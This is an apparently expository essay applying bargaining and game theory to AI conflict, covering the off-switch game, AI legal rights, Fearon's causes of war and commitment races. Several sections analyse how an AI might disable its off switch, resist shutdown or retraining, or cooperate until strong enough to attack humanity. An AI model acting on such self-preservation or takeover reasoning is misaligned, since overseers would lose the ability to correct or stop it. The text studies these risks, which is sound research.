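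Later work supports the view that uncertainty matters. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first sends the robot a signal about their preferences, which the robot uses to estimate their utilities. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty would wait so often that it would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

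B may not remain valuable as a source of information, because the game assumes that A can learn only from the person's decision. Suppose the person errs 20% of the time, which makes waiting worth 6 − 14 × 0.2 = 3.2. If A could instead disable the switch and do research that reveals the action's true value but reduces the payoff by 1, it would expect to get 6 − 1 = 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give a robot an incentive to disable its switch. As A gets better at research, it will have fewer reasons to keep B in control.

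The game also assumes that A wants what is best for B. An A that only wants to make pumps has no doubt about its goal, though it may be unsure about the facts. B might know whether a new mine will flood, for example, and A would then benefit from B's advice. But if B blocks the mine only when it would spoil B's view, A learns nothing about flooding from the veto. Suppose A's odds and payoffs are the same as before, and B blocks the mine half the time for reasons unrelated to them. Waiting for B's decision is then worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1 to A, which is worse than dropping the plan. The off-switch argument is therefore mainly a reason to design machines that are uncertain about what people want. It is a much weaker reason to expect an optimiser with unrelated goals to submit to anyone's veto.

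### Rights that make trade enforceable

Even when trade and information make peace worth more than conflict, A may still attack if it expects B to attack first. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law currently pushes people and capable AI systems towards this kind of conflict, because it treats AI systems as their developers' property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and a system that expects this has good reason to resist.

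Their model is meant for AI systems of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but can't be reliably overpowered by. It treats humanity as one player and AI as another, and each can either attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side. Each cell of the table lists the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
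|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 from peace. The exact numbers are invented, but their order reflects the assumptions that a successful attacker can take the loser's resources and that attacking is better than defending.

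An obvious remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. In the model, such rights transfer value from humans to the AI. Suppose humans still exploit an AI that doesn't fight back, but the rights leave it with 1,500 of the 5,000. That is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. The humans keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AI, so neither side wants to change its strategy.

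But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, no transfer works. The AI must receive more than 1,000 to prefer not to fight, which leaves the humans with less than 3,000. Even where a suitable transfer exists, the AI may doubt that the humans will keep honouring rights that require them to give something up. The more generous the rights are, the more the humans could gain by abolishing them.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attacker might leave no court to enforce it and nobody to bring a lawsuit. But courts could enforce small agreements, such as a trade of computing power for a vaccine design. Without enforcement, even a sale can be a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a buyer who already has the goods does better by not paying. In their model,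 the threat of a lawsuit reduces the reward for cheating from 5 to 2, while an honest trade gives each side 3.

Each side earns only three units from a trade, compared with 5,000 from an attack, but an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. If both expect to trade at least that many times, neither gains by attacking a partner that keeps trading. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue gives it some protection from people who would damage it or extort better terms.

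Salib and Goldstein leave out the discounting of later rewards, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. This is true only if each trade is worth less than 0.06% less than the one before. With a discount of 0.1% per trade, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, so trade never becomes more valuable than a one-sided attack. A discount below 0.06% may be realistic if the two sides make a great many trades at once, but an agent that expects trade to end soon, or that is in a hurry, could still prefer to attack.

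Even with enough trade, attacking remains the best response to an attack, because it brings 1,000 instead of 0. The game is now a Stag Hunt, in which peace depends on trust. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth 5,500 to each side and A thinks B will trade with probability *q*. For A, trading is worth 5,500*q*, while attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), so A should trade only if *q* is above two thirds. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to one sixth. More profitable trade therefore allows peace between agents that trust each other less. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights could also build trust, by showing that humans intend to trade.

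The argument draws on evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But all of this evidence comes from trade between humans, and none of it involves a partner that can copy itself or might soon be able to do without the other side.

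### When one side is far stronger

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights offer no protection against an AI system that could defeat humanity with almost no risk or loss and has nothing to gain from trade. Such a system would have no reason to respect a court, and people would have no way to make it pay damages. In the comparison between *F* and *D* − *K*, *K* (what the system loses by attacking) is close to zero, and a free humanity adds nothing to its score.

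They expect few systems to be this powerful. A system that was almost certain to win a war might still prefer trade if the war would destroy much of what it wanted. As in the contest over the electricity, the losses from fighting leave room for a division that both sides prefer. People could also prepare to destroy resources that an attacker would want, such as the factories that make advanced chips. This would protect them only while the system could neither prevent the destruction nor replace what it lost.

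A more difficult problem is that trade could make the stronger side too strong. An AI system with property rights could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. It might cooperate while its power was moderate, then attack once it no longer needed people. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack while they still have a chance of winning.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems the rights to improve themselves, to reproduce and to keep their activities private. They would also require systems to disclose how they use computing power and impose heavy penalties for seeking power. Fines and trading bans can deter a system that owns property and earns money, but a system without rights has little to lose from them, especially if it already expects to be shut down. These penalties depend on human institutions staying strong enough to detect and punish violations.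 They become less reliable as the system grows more capable, even though people would need them most then.

In the model, without rights, both sides attack immediately, so granting rights can only delay or prevent a conflict. That conclusion depends on the game being a Prisoner's Dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that relations without rights might instead resemble a Stag Hunt or Chicken, and that they chose the dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. If a one-sided attack were worth 2,900 instead of 5,000, ignoring each other would be an equilibrium even without rights. Granting rights could then still make peace more valuable, but it could also give a system that would have remained peaceful the resources to stop needing people.

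## Why rational agents sometimes fight at a loss to both

Agents that can negotiate can agree on who gets what, as well as attack each other or leave each other alone. Fighting destroys resources that they could have shared, so some agreement should suit both of them better than a fight, yet wars keep happening. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that most standard explanations don't solve this puzzle. Saying that each side expected to gain from war, or that no higher authority was there to stop them, doesn't explain why two rational sides failed to reach a deal that both would have preferred.

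### The range of acceptable divisions

Suppose A and B again dispute 100 units of electricity, but A now wins a fight with probability 0.7 and each side loses 15 units by fighting. War is worth 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 to A and 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15 to B. A prefers any share above 55 to war. B prefers any share above 15, which leaves A less than 85. Any division that gives A between 55 and 85 units is therefore better than war for both sides.

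Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If the whole prize counts as 1, *p* is A's chance of winning, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the costs of fighting, the range for A's share runs from

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

The bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. Where the range lies depends on strength, not fairness. Here, an even split is outside it because A would rather fight than accept 50.

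The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each would be at least as happy with half of the prize for certain as with an even chance of all of it. The third is that the prize can be divided finely enough for some split to fall within the range. Fearon considers all three reasonable for most disputes between states.

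If A and B know all the numbers, and A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, A asks for 85. B gets 15 whether it accepts or fights, so it has no reason to refuse. (We assume from here on that an agent accepts when the two options are equal.) The two agents avoid war, and A takes the entire benefit of avoiding it because A makes the only demand.

### Private information and bluffing

Both sides may be too optimistic about winning. If each is certain of victory, each expects 100 − 15 = 85 from war, and no division gives both of them 85. In this example, the bargaining range disappears whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.3.

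Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argues that rational agents with the same information would make the same estimate of a war's likely outcome. If their estimates differ, each must have private information, such as the quality of its weapons or how much loss it will tolerate. But rational agents would realise that their estimates are incomplete, and that by pooling what they know they could find a deal that avoids war. So private information alone does not explain war either, and something must also stop the agents from sharing it.

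Suppose that B may be weak, in which case A wins with probability 0.7 as before, or tough, in which case A's chance is only 0.5. B knows which it is and A does not. A tough B expects 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 from war, so it rejects any demand above 65. A has two sensible demands:

| A's demand | If B is weak | If B is tough |
|---|---|---|
| 65 (safe) | B accepts, A gets 65 | B accepts, A gets 65 |
| 85 (greedy) | B accepts, A gets 85 | B fights, A gets 35 on average |

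If A thinks B is weak with probability *w*, the greedy demand is worth 85*w* + 35(1 − *w*), or 35 + 50*w*. This is more than 65 when *w* is above 0.6. An A that is 80% sure B is weak therefore demands 85. That demand is worth 75 on average, but it leads to war one time in five. Each side then expects 35, although an even split would have given each 50.

A has made no error of reasoning here. It knew the risk and took it because the likely gain was larger. Fearon proves that when B's cost of fighting could lie anywhere in a range, A's best demand still carries some risk of war, unless war is very costly for A. But private information doesn't make war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

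A learns nothing if B announces that it is tough, because a weak B would make the same announcement. If A believed it, the weak B's share would rise from 15 to 35. Fearon proves that if announcements carry no penalty and A doesn't pick its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war stays the same.

A signal of toughness is convincing only if it uses up more than a weak B would gain by sending it. A weak B gains 20 units by passing for tough, so a mobilisation that uses up 21 units would prove that B is not weak. But a tough B has no reason to signal in this example, because A's safe demand leaves it with 35, exactly what it expects from fighting. It would signal only if A's offers left it with more than that.

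States signal their resolve by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public threats that would hurt their leaders politically if they backed down. Fearon points out that actions which create a real risk of war work especially well, since a determined state has less to fear from them than a bluffing one. Even honest signals can therefore cause the war they were meant to prevent.

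Fearon gives a historical example of each problem. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because Germany's leaders knew that Russia had reason to say this whether or not it was true. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but Russia would not have believed Japanese claims about the quality of their troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

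Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information does not explain long wars well. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know a good deal about each other's strength and resolve, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Some wars start because uncertainty has fallen. Britain made concessions to Hitler while his aims were unclear, and became more willing to fight as they became clearer.

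### Promises that a stronger agent would break

Fearon's other main cause of war is that a rational agent may be unable to commit to a deal, which can lead to war even if neither side has secrets.

Suppose that A and B dispute 100 units in each of two periods. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on, but each side loses 15 units by fighting. A's chance of winning is 0.7 now but will fall to 0.2 in the next period. War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125 to A and 0.3 × 200 − 15 = 45 to B. The most B can give A to keep the peace in the first period is all 100 units. In the second period, A could expect only 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5 from fighting, so if B sets the terms then, as the rising side does in Fearon's model, it will offer A just 5. Peace is therefore worth at most 105 to A, which is less than the 125 it expects from war, so A attacks at once.

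Both would do better if B could bind itself to leave A 30 units in the second period. A would get 130 instead of 125, and B would get 70 instead of 45. But B would then gain 25 units by breaking the promise, and A would be too weak to punish it. Both sides can foresee this, so A has no reason to believe the promise.

Fearon emphasises that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. In 1914, Germany's leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but nobody could have held it to that promise once its army had grown. The rising side can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of "compensation", by which a state that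 gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

In the example, the outcome depends on who sets the terms. If A could make the demands in the second period, it could get 35 units, since B would expect 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65 from fighting. Peace would then be worth up to 135 to A, so it would have no reason to attack. According to Powell, war is unavoidable no matter who makes the offers if the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. This surplus is what is left of the total after each side has received what it could secure by fighting, which in the example is 200 − 125 − 45 = 30.

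B can secure 45 units now and 65 later, a rise of 20, so peace is still possible. If A's chance of winning were instead going to fall to 0.05, B could secure 80 later, a rise of 35. A would need at least 125 units over the two periods, and B would hold out for 80 in the second. Together they would need 205 units, but only 200 are available, so no peaceful division can satisfy both. Large, rapid shifts in power are therefore the most dangerous.

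Powell shows that the same mechanism explains two other situations that Fearon describes, one of which is an advantage to striking first. For example, in a single contest over 100 units where each side loses 15 units by fighting, A might win with probability 0.9 if it attacks by surprise and 0.5 if B does. A then holds back only if its share is at least 90 − 15 = 75, and B only if its share is at least 50 − 15 = 35. Together they need 110 units, so no division is stable, although there are divisions that both prefer to war. This happens whenever striking first changes A's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of the prize (here 0.4 against 0.3).

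Repeated dealings don't help if a successful surprise attack eliminates the victim, because the victim can't retaliate later. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every stable division. European leaders greatly overestimated the benefits of attacking in July 1914, but even they did not reason that one side would attack whatever they agreed. Smaller first-strike advantages still shrink the bargaining range, which makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

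Rational agents may also fight when a concession would itself change the balance of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant to give them up, largely because they thought he would use the advantage to demand more. The islands might have been a small loss in exchange for peace, but Stalin couldn't commit himself to demanding nothing further.

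### Prizes that cannot be divided

If A and B are fighting over a control room that only one of them can occupy, there may be no way to give A a share between 55 and 85. Fearon accepts that this could explain a war in principle but finds it unconvincing in practice. The side that gets the prize can compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere, or the two can take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

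Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. War is itself a sort of lottery for the control room, so A and B could instead hold a peaceful lottery with the same odds. It would be worth 70 to A and 30 to B, which is 15 more for each than war. The real difficulty is that if B loses the draw, it has nothing and can still expect 15 from fighting. A therefore can't rely on the lottery unless B can commit itself to accepting the result. The argument also covers agents that enjoy gambling, because the lottery offers them the same gamble as war without the losses.

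### A fuller list of causes

Fearon assumes that rational agents will find an efficient equilibrium if one exists. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) drop this assumption in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which is about conflict between systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly human abilities or better. They keep private information and the inability to commit as causes of conflict, and add miscoordination and preferences that make conflict attractive.

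Miscoordination can happen even if both sides know all the numbers. Suppose A binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 75 units, and B binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 35. Each demand is within the bargaining range, but together they come to 110, more than the 100 available, so A and B go to war. Each may have acted sensibly given what it expected. If A thought B would probably settle for 25, committing to 75 was a good bet. Better ways to commit don't solve this problem, and may encourage agents to race to commit first.

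Preferences matter because they determine what each side counts as a loss. Suppose that A and B are spiteful, and each counts every unit the other receives as half a unit lost. A now needs at least 65 units to prefer peace, and B won't let A have more than 75, so the range of divisions both would accept shrinks from 30 units to 10. If each counts the other's gain as a full unit lost, the range disappears, because whatever one side loses in war counts as an equal gain for the other. An unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept less than it wanted, has a similar effect.

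Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, considers pure spite unlikely but gives reasons why AI systems might acquire milder forms of it. A system rewarded in training for beating its opponents, rather than for its own score, has a reason to accept a loss if they lose more. A system that learns its goals from people might also mistake their negotiating biases for their real preferences.

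Clifton argues informally that the list of causes is complete for conflicts with inefficient outcomes. The argument runs as follows:

- Suppose that agents know everything relevant about each other, can make binding commitments conditional on each other's commitments, and can settle matters by a shared lottery. A theorem by Adam Kalai and colleagues from 2010 then implies that any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself is available in equilibrium. If no equilibrium is efficient, the agents must therefore lack the ability to commit or to hold the lottery that they need.
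- If they don't know everything about each other, private information can also rule out efficient equilibria, but only when the agents cannot or will not disclose it.
- If an efficient equilibrium exists, they may still settle on an inefficient one, as when two hunters both expect the other to hunt hares.
- If they are not in equilibrium at all, either they were aiming for efficient outcomes that don't fit together, or at least one of them played a strategy that no efficient equilibrium includes. It might do the latter if it feared that the other would punish cooperation, which Clifton considers implausible.

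This argument does not cover spite and similar preferences. In the extreme case, one agent prefers conflict to any agreement the other would accept, so the conflict is not inefficient by the agents' own standards. Milder forms of these preferences make the other causes of conflict more likely to lead to war.

The argument applies only to agents that maximise expected utility. Fearon suspects that ordinary limits on reasoning explain many of the disagreements about strength that precede wars. If a rival refuses to back down, a rational leader should conclude that the rival may be stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in an international crisis. Very capable optimisers should make fewer such mistakes, but that would remove only the causes of war that depend on mistakes.

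### How advanced agents might escape these traps

People can't open their minds for inspection or rewrite their own motives, but software might be able to do both. AI systems could therefore solve informational and commitment problems in ways that have never been available to states.

The simplest is verifiable disclosure, in which an agent proves what it claims instead of just announcing it. Suppose that a tough B can prove its strength and gains at least a little by doing so. Then if B stays silent, A can infer that B is weak and safely demand 85. When there are many possible levels of strength, the strongest agents disclose first. The next strongest then have a reason to disclose too, to avoid being mistaken for weaker agents, and so on down the scale. Economists call this "unravelling".

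Rational agents may fight when proving their strength would also expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war. One has an army that may be weak or strong, and a vulnerable point in one of two places. Its rival would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't guess. The rival would demand less if inspectors confirmed that the army was strong, but the inspectors would also discover the vulnerable point. A strong country may therefore keep them out, and if the rival thinks the army is probably weak, the two go to war.

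DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each agent submits a device that first reads the other agents' devices. If the others have all committed to the agreed plan, the device reveals its owner's information to them and carries out its owner's part of the plan. If an agent has not committed, the device withholds the information from that agent and punishes it. The strong country could then prove its strength only if its rival had committed not to exploit the vulnerable point.

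They prove that with such devices, agents can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could get if the others punished it and withheld their private information from it. These include efficient outcomes that unconditional disclosure can't always achieve.

The agents need a way to read each other's commitments without learning each other's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent could place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agents' commitment devices have decided to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. No outside judge has to make decisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs that can serve as these devices by reading and running each other.

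Agents could solve commitment problems by changing what they want. An optimiser would normally resist this, since a version of itself with new goals would do less for the old ones. But in the two-period contest, B could serve its original goal by rewriting its utility function so that it wants A to have 30 units in the second period. B would then end up with 70 units instead of the 45 it expects from war. If B only pretended to change and A believed it, B could end up with 95. A therefore needs to see the new goals for itself and rule out any hidden mechanism that would restore the old ones later.

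The two could also build a joint successor, a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty, and hand control to it. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". Both sides can help design the system they will have to trust. A successor whose goal is to deliver 30 units to A in the second period will do so even when B could have refused.

### Verification, time and computation

Each of these methods depends on verification. B has to show that the code it shares is complete and actually controls its behaviour. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code, and that differently built commitments may not work together. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise the second problem. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in a vast set of numbers, so separately trained systems might not understand each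 other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. When DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote, no AI system or human institution met the conditions of their theorem, which they present as an ideal standard to work towards.

Agents may also lack the time to design a more transparent successor. The work could take effort needed for defence, and an agent that stops to do it might fall behind its rivals. In the two-period contest, A's best opportunity to fight is now. If a trustworthy joint successor takes longer than one period to build, A must give up that opportunity before knowing whether the project will succeed. Clifton expects this pressure to be greatest early in a period when several AI systems are rapidly gaining power.

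A system might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before it can inspect another system, redesign itself or foresee that it will need these abilities to avoid conflict. Clifton thinks such early systems might be little better than people at solving these problems.

Even much more advanced agents may face limits on computation. A large and complex civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on too many details to disclose in a short description, and the only way to determine it may be to run computationally demanding simulations of what the civilisation would do. Each side would also have to check that the other had not falsified its simulation.

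Making commitments somewhat more credible could increase the total damage, because agents might make more threats and carry more of them out. Clifton reports that unpublished models at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, support this possibility. Even perfectly credible commitments could clash, because an agent may have to commit before it knows what others have committed to. Clifton suggests that agents could reduce this danger by adding a fallback to each commitment: another round of bargaining if their demands turn out to be incompatible. They would have to add the fallback before the clash occurred.

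### War between humanity and AI systems

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems with different goals. The systems could fight without forming a state, as a corporation they run, a group of copies acting together or a loosely organised rebellion within a human state. Goldstein argues that three causes of war would be unusually strong in such a conflict: failures of information, shifts in power and a lack of focal points.

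The two sides could easily disagree about who would win, because they would have no earlier wars to learn from and much of the fighting might take place over computer networks. An AI's benchmark score is little help in estimating its chance of winning a war, and even its developers may not understand how it will behave in new conditions. Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone would not make the two sides disagree, since both could be equally uncertain and agree on the odds. But they might analyse the same evidence in different ways, and some people may refuse to believe that a machine could be a serious opponent. With so little reliable information, bluffing could also have a larger effect than usual.

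Humanity is in A's position in the two-period contest, because it can expect AI systems to become stronger. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect this: investment in computing power and data makes systems more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems can help improve AI systems. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they don't let the sides adjust their agreement along the way, as a gradual shift does. Some of the most obvious compromises would also shift power. If people allow AI systems a limited right to improve themselves, the systems become stronger and can demand more. If the systems accept an off switch, they become weaker and have to trust people not to use it.

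Focal points mainly affect how far a war would spread once it had begun. Schelling used the term for solutions that stand out to both sides even without discussion, such as stopping at a river or not using nuclear weapons. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a Stag Hunt:

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
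| **A fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

With these payoffs, A should show restraint only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies can often expect restraint from each other, because each side has cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. AI systems might have neither, and their data centres might be inside human cities. People would then find it hard to offer AI systems restraint in return for theirs.

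Goldstein's proposals follow from these causes. People could measure AI capabilities better, limit how fast they grow, and give AI systems counterparts to the things people want to protect, perhaps even a territory in Antarctica. AI systems could also take part in democratic politics, since democracies have rarely fought each other. Limiting capability growth faces the same problem as the compromises on self-improvement. AI systems with enough power to bargain would have reason to resist the limits, so it would be easier to introduce them before AI systems had that power.

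These arguments give reasons why war might occur but do not establish how likely it is. They also apply only while the two sides have roughly comparable power. Goldstein restricts the model to this case because systems much weaker than people would pose little threat, while far stronger ones would have no need to bargain.

The formula for the bargaining range shows why. If A is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, it will accept no less than all 100 units. B gains nothing by resisting, so there may be no war, but peace leaves B with nothing. If AI systems gain power as quickly as Goldstein fears, the two sides may have reason to bargain for only a short period.

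## Threats, deterrence and mutual destruction

An agent can sometimes get its way by threatening a fight. Suppose that A and B each draw 50 units of electricity through a shared cable. A demands 20 of B's units and says that it will otherwise cut the cable, which would leave both with nothing. If B believes this, it hands over the units and the cable stays intact. But if B refuses, A would lose its own 50 units by carrying out the threat. B can foresee that A would rather keep them, so B has no reason to comply.

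### What makes a threat credible

A's demand relies on a threat, which is a statement that if B refuses, A will do something it would then prefer not to do. A warning tells B about something A would want to do anyway. For example, if B's smelter is about to burn out A's pumps, A can warn that it will disconnect B, and B can believe this because disconnecting B would save the pumps. A commitment changes A's situation so that A can't back down, or would lose more by backing down than by going ahead.

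Suppose A hands a deposit worth 60 units to a third party, who will keep it if B refuses and A backs down. After a refusal, backing down would leave A with 50 − 60 = −10 units, which is worse than the 0 it gets by cutting the cable. B therefore pays, because 30 units are better than none. A ends up with 70 units and gets its deposit back.

A successful threat uses almost no resources, but a failed one can ruin both sides. A's threat fails if B never hears about the deposit, has already committed to refusing, or expects A to cut the cable even after payment. Clifton points out that carrying out a threat takes resources and may bring retaliation or legal action. Clifton also notes that laws typically don't let people commit to a threat by asking to be locked up if they fail to carry it out. Software that can rewrite its own goals might not face this limit on its commitments.

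### Rational drivers who crash

Rational agents can still end up in disaster. In the randomising equilibrium of Chicken, each driver dares with probability 0.1, so 1% of meetings end in a crash even though neither driver has made a mistake. Over 100 such meetings, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

Making the crash worse makes the drivers more careful. If each driver loses *C* units in a crash instead of 100, each dares with probability 10/*C* in this equilibrium. When *C* is 1,000, they crash once in 10,000 meetings, and each driver's average loss from crashes falls from 1 unit per meeting to 0.1. This is the attraction of deterring war by making it unbearable. But the calculation assumes that the drivers play this equilibrium. If each is confident that the other will swerve, both dare and crash, however large *C* is.

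### The threat that leaves something to chance

A state can't easily make others believe that it would start a nuclear war over an island, because the war would harm it far more than losing the island would. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state takes a step that might lead to war without anyone deciding to start one, such as sending warships into disputed waters, where a nervous captain might open fire. The state can credibly threaten this because the step carries only a small chance of war.

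Suppose the island is worth 20 to A and 10 to B, and war would mean a loss of 100 for each. A raises the risk of war to 12%. If B then gives way, A's expected payoff from running the risk is 0.88 × 20 − 0.12 × 100 = 5.6. B's expected payoff from standing firm would be 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100 = −3.2, even if A were certain to give up afterwards. B therefore does better to back down, although it knows that A would never start a war on purpose.

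Brinkmanship is this kind of competition in taking risks, and it favours the side that cares more about the prize or less about the danger. A state also gains by appearing reckless. Neither side knows how much risk the other will accept, so both can keep raising it, each believing the other is about to give way. Brinkmanship works only if the risk is real, so states that use it often enough should expect a war eventually.

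### When mutual deterrence is stable

Deterrence aims to prevent an action by making its consequences worse than doing nothing. Suppose that A would gain *G* by attacking B, and that B's retaliation would cost A *L*. Let *s* be the probability that B can still retaliate after the attack, and *a* the probability that B correctly identifies the attacker. If B always retaliates when it can, A holds back when

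*G* < *s* × *a* × *L*

If *G* is 30, *L* is 100, and *s* and *a* are both 0.9, A expects to lose 81 units through retaliation and does not attack. If the attack is hard to trace and *a* is only 0.3, the expected loss is 27 and A attacks. The result is the same if *a* stays at 0.9 but a surprise attack would destroy most of B's weapons, reducing *s* to 0.3. Nuclear states hide missiles in submarines to keep *s* high.

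A also has to know which actions B will punish. If B's red lines are vague, A may cross one by accident or advance in steps that each seem too small to provoke a response. Finally, deterrence requires that neither side have much to gain from striking first, since a large enough advantage rules out any stable agreement. When both sides can retaliate even after being struck first, a state that fears an attack can wait to find out whether its fear is justified.

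### Races to commit first

A driver can win at Chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, if the other driver sees this in time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to make such commitments as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. Because these agents disregard how their present options came about, they will swerve for an opponent that has thrown out its wheel, even if the opponent did this purely to exploit them.

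Gathering information can put such an agent at a disadvantage. If A studies B and learns that B has already bound itself to dare, A's best response is to swerve. If A binds itself without looking, B may have to swerve instead. So both agents have a reason to commit before thinking about each other, and their commitments may be incompatible, like the demands for 75 and 35 units that led to war in an earlier example.

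Committing without checking whether the other side has already committed is still a gamble. Suppose there is a probability *x* that B has already bound itself to dare. If A binds itself too, it gets −100 if B is bound and 10 if B isn't. If A checks first, it swerves and gets −10 if B is bound, and we assume that both swerve and get 0 if B isn't. Binding itself without checking is better for A only if *x* is below 0.1. Deciding whether to commit is therefore another game of Chicken, played earlier, with the same equilibrium and the same 1% risk of a crash.

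An agent could protect itself by refusing all demands that opponents have committed to in order to exploit it. If others knew this, they would gain nothing by making such commitments. But this policy is itself a commitment, and two agents with different ideas of exploitation can still clash. If there are fewer than 110 units to divide, A considers 60 its fair share and B won't accept less than 50, both may refuse to give way on principle.

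Clifton notes that transparency could make these races better or worse. A country that monitors its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. Agents could also agree on a waiting period in which they can withdraw conflicting commitments, although they might then race to make the final decision.

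### Surrogate goals

Other proposals are meant to reduce the damage when agents do carry out threats. One, which Clifton credits to Tobias Baumann, is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives threateners a harmless target.

Suppose B runs a hospital, and A threatens to cut off its power unless B pays. B could modify itself to mind the destruction of a heap of scrap metal as much as the power cut. A can then threaten the scrap instead. If B pays, the result is the same as before. If B refuses and A follows through, the scrap is destroyed and the patients are safe.

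This works only if B is just as willing to give in as before. If B resists threats to the scrap more firmly, A will go back to threatening the hospital. If B gives in more easily, or if the scrap is much easier to attack, A will make more threats. As with any change of goals, A must also be able to verify that this one is genuine and permanent. A surrogate goal offers no protection against an agent that wants the hospital's electricity for itself.

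### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to a game that makes no player worse off, and can make at least one better off, however the players would have played the original game. It addresses a problem with ordinary compromises. Two drivers heading towards each other could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would lose by agreeing. If both expect this, no such compromise looks attractive to both.

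Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken in which B can also concede.

| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B would never concede, because swerving is better for B than conceding, whatever A does. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, 8, which the players could share. They sign a binding agreement under which each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the two written choices together determine what they do.

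| A writes | B writes | What they do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
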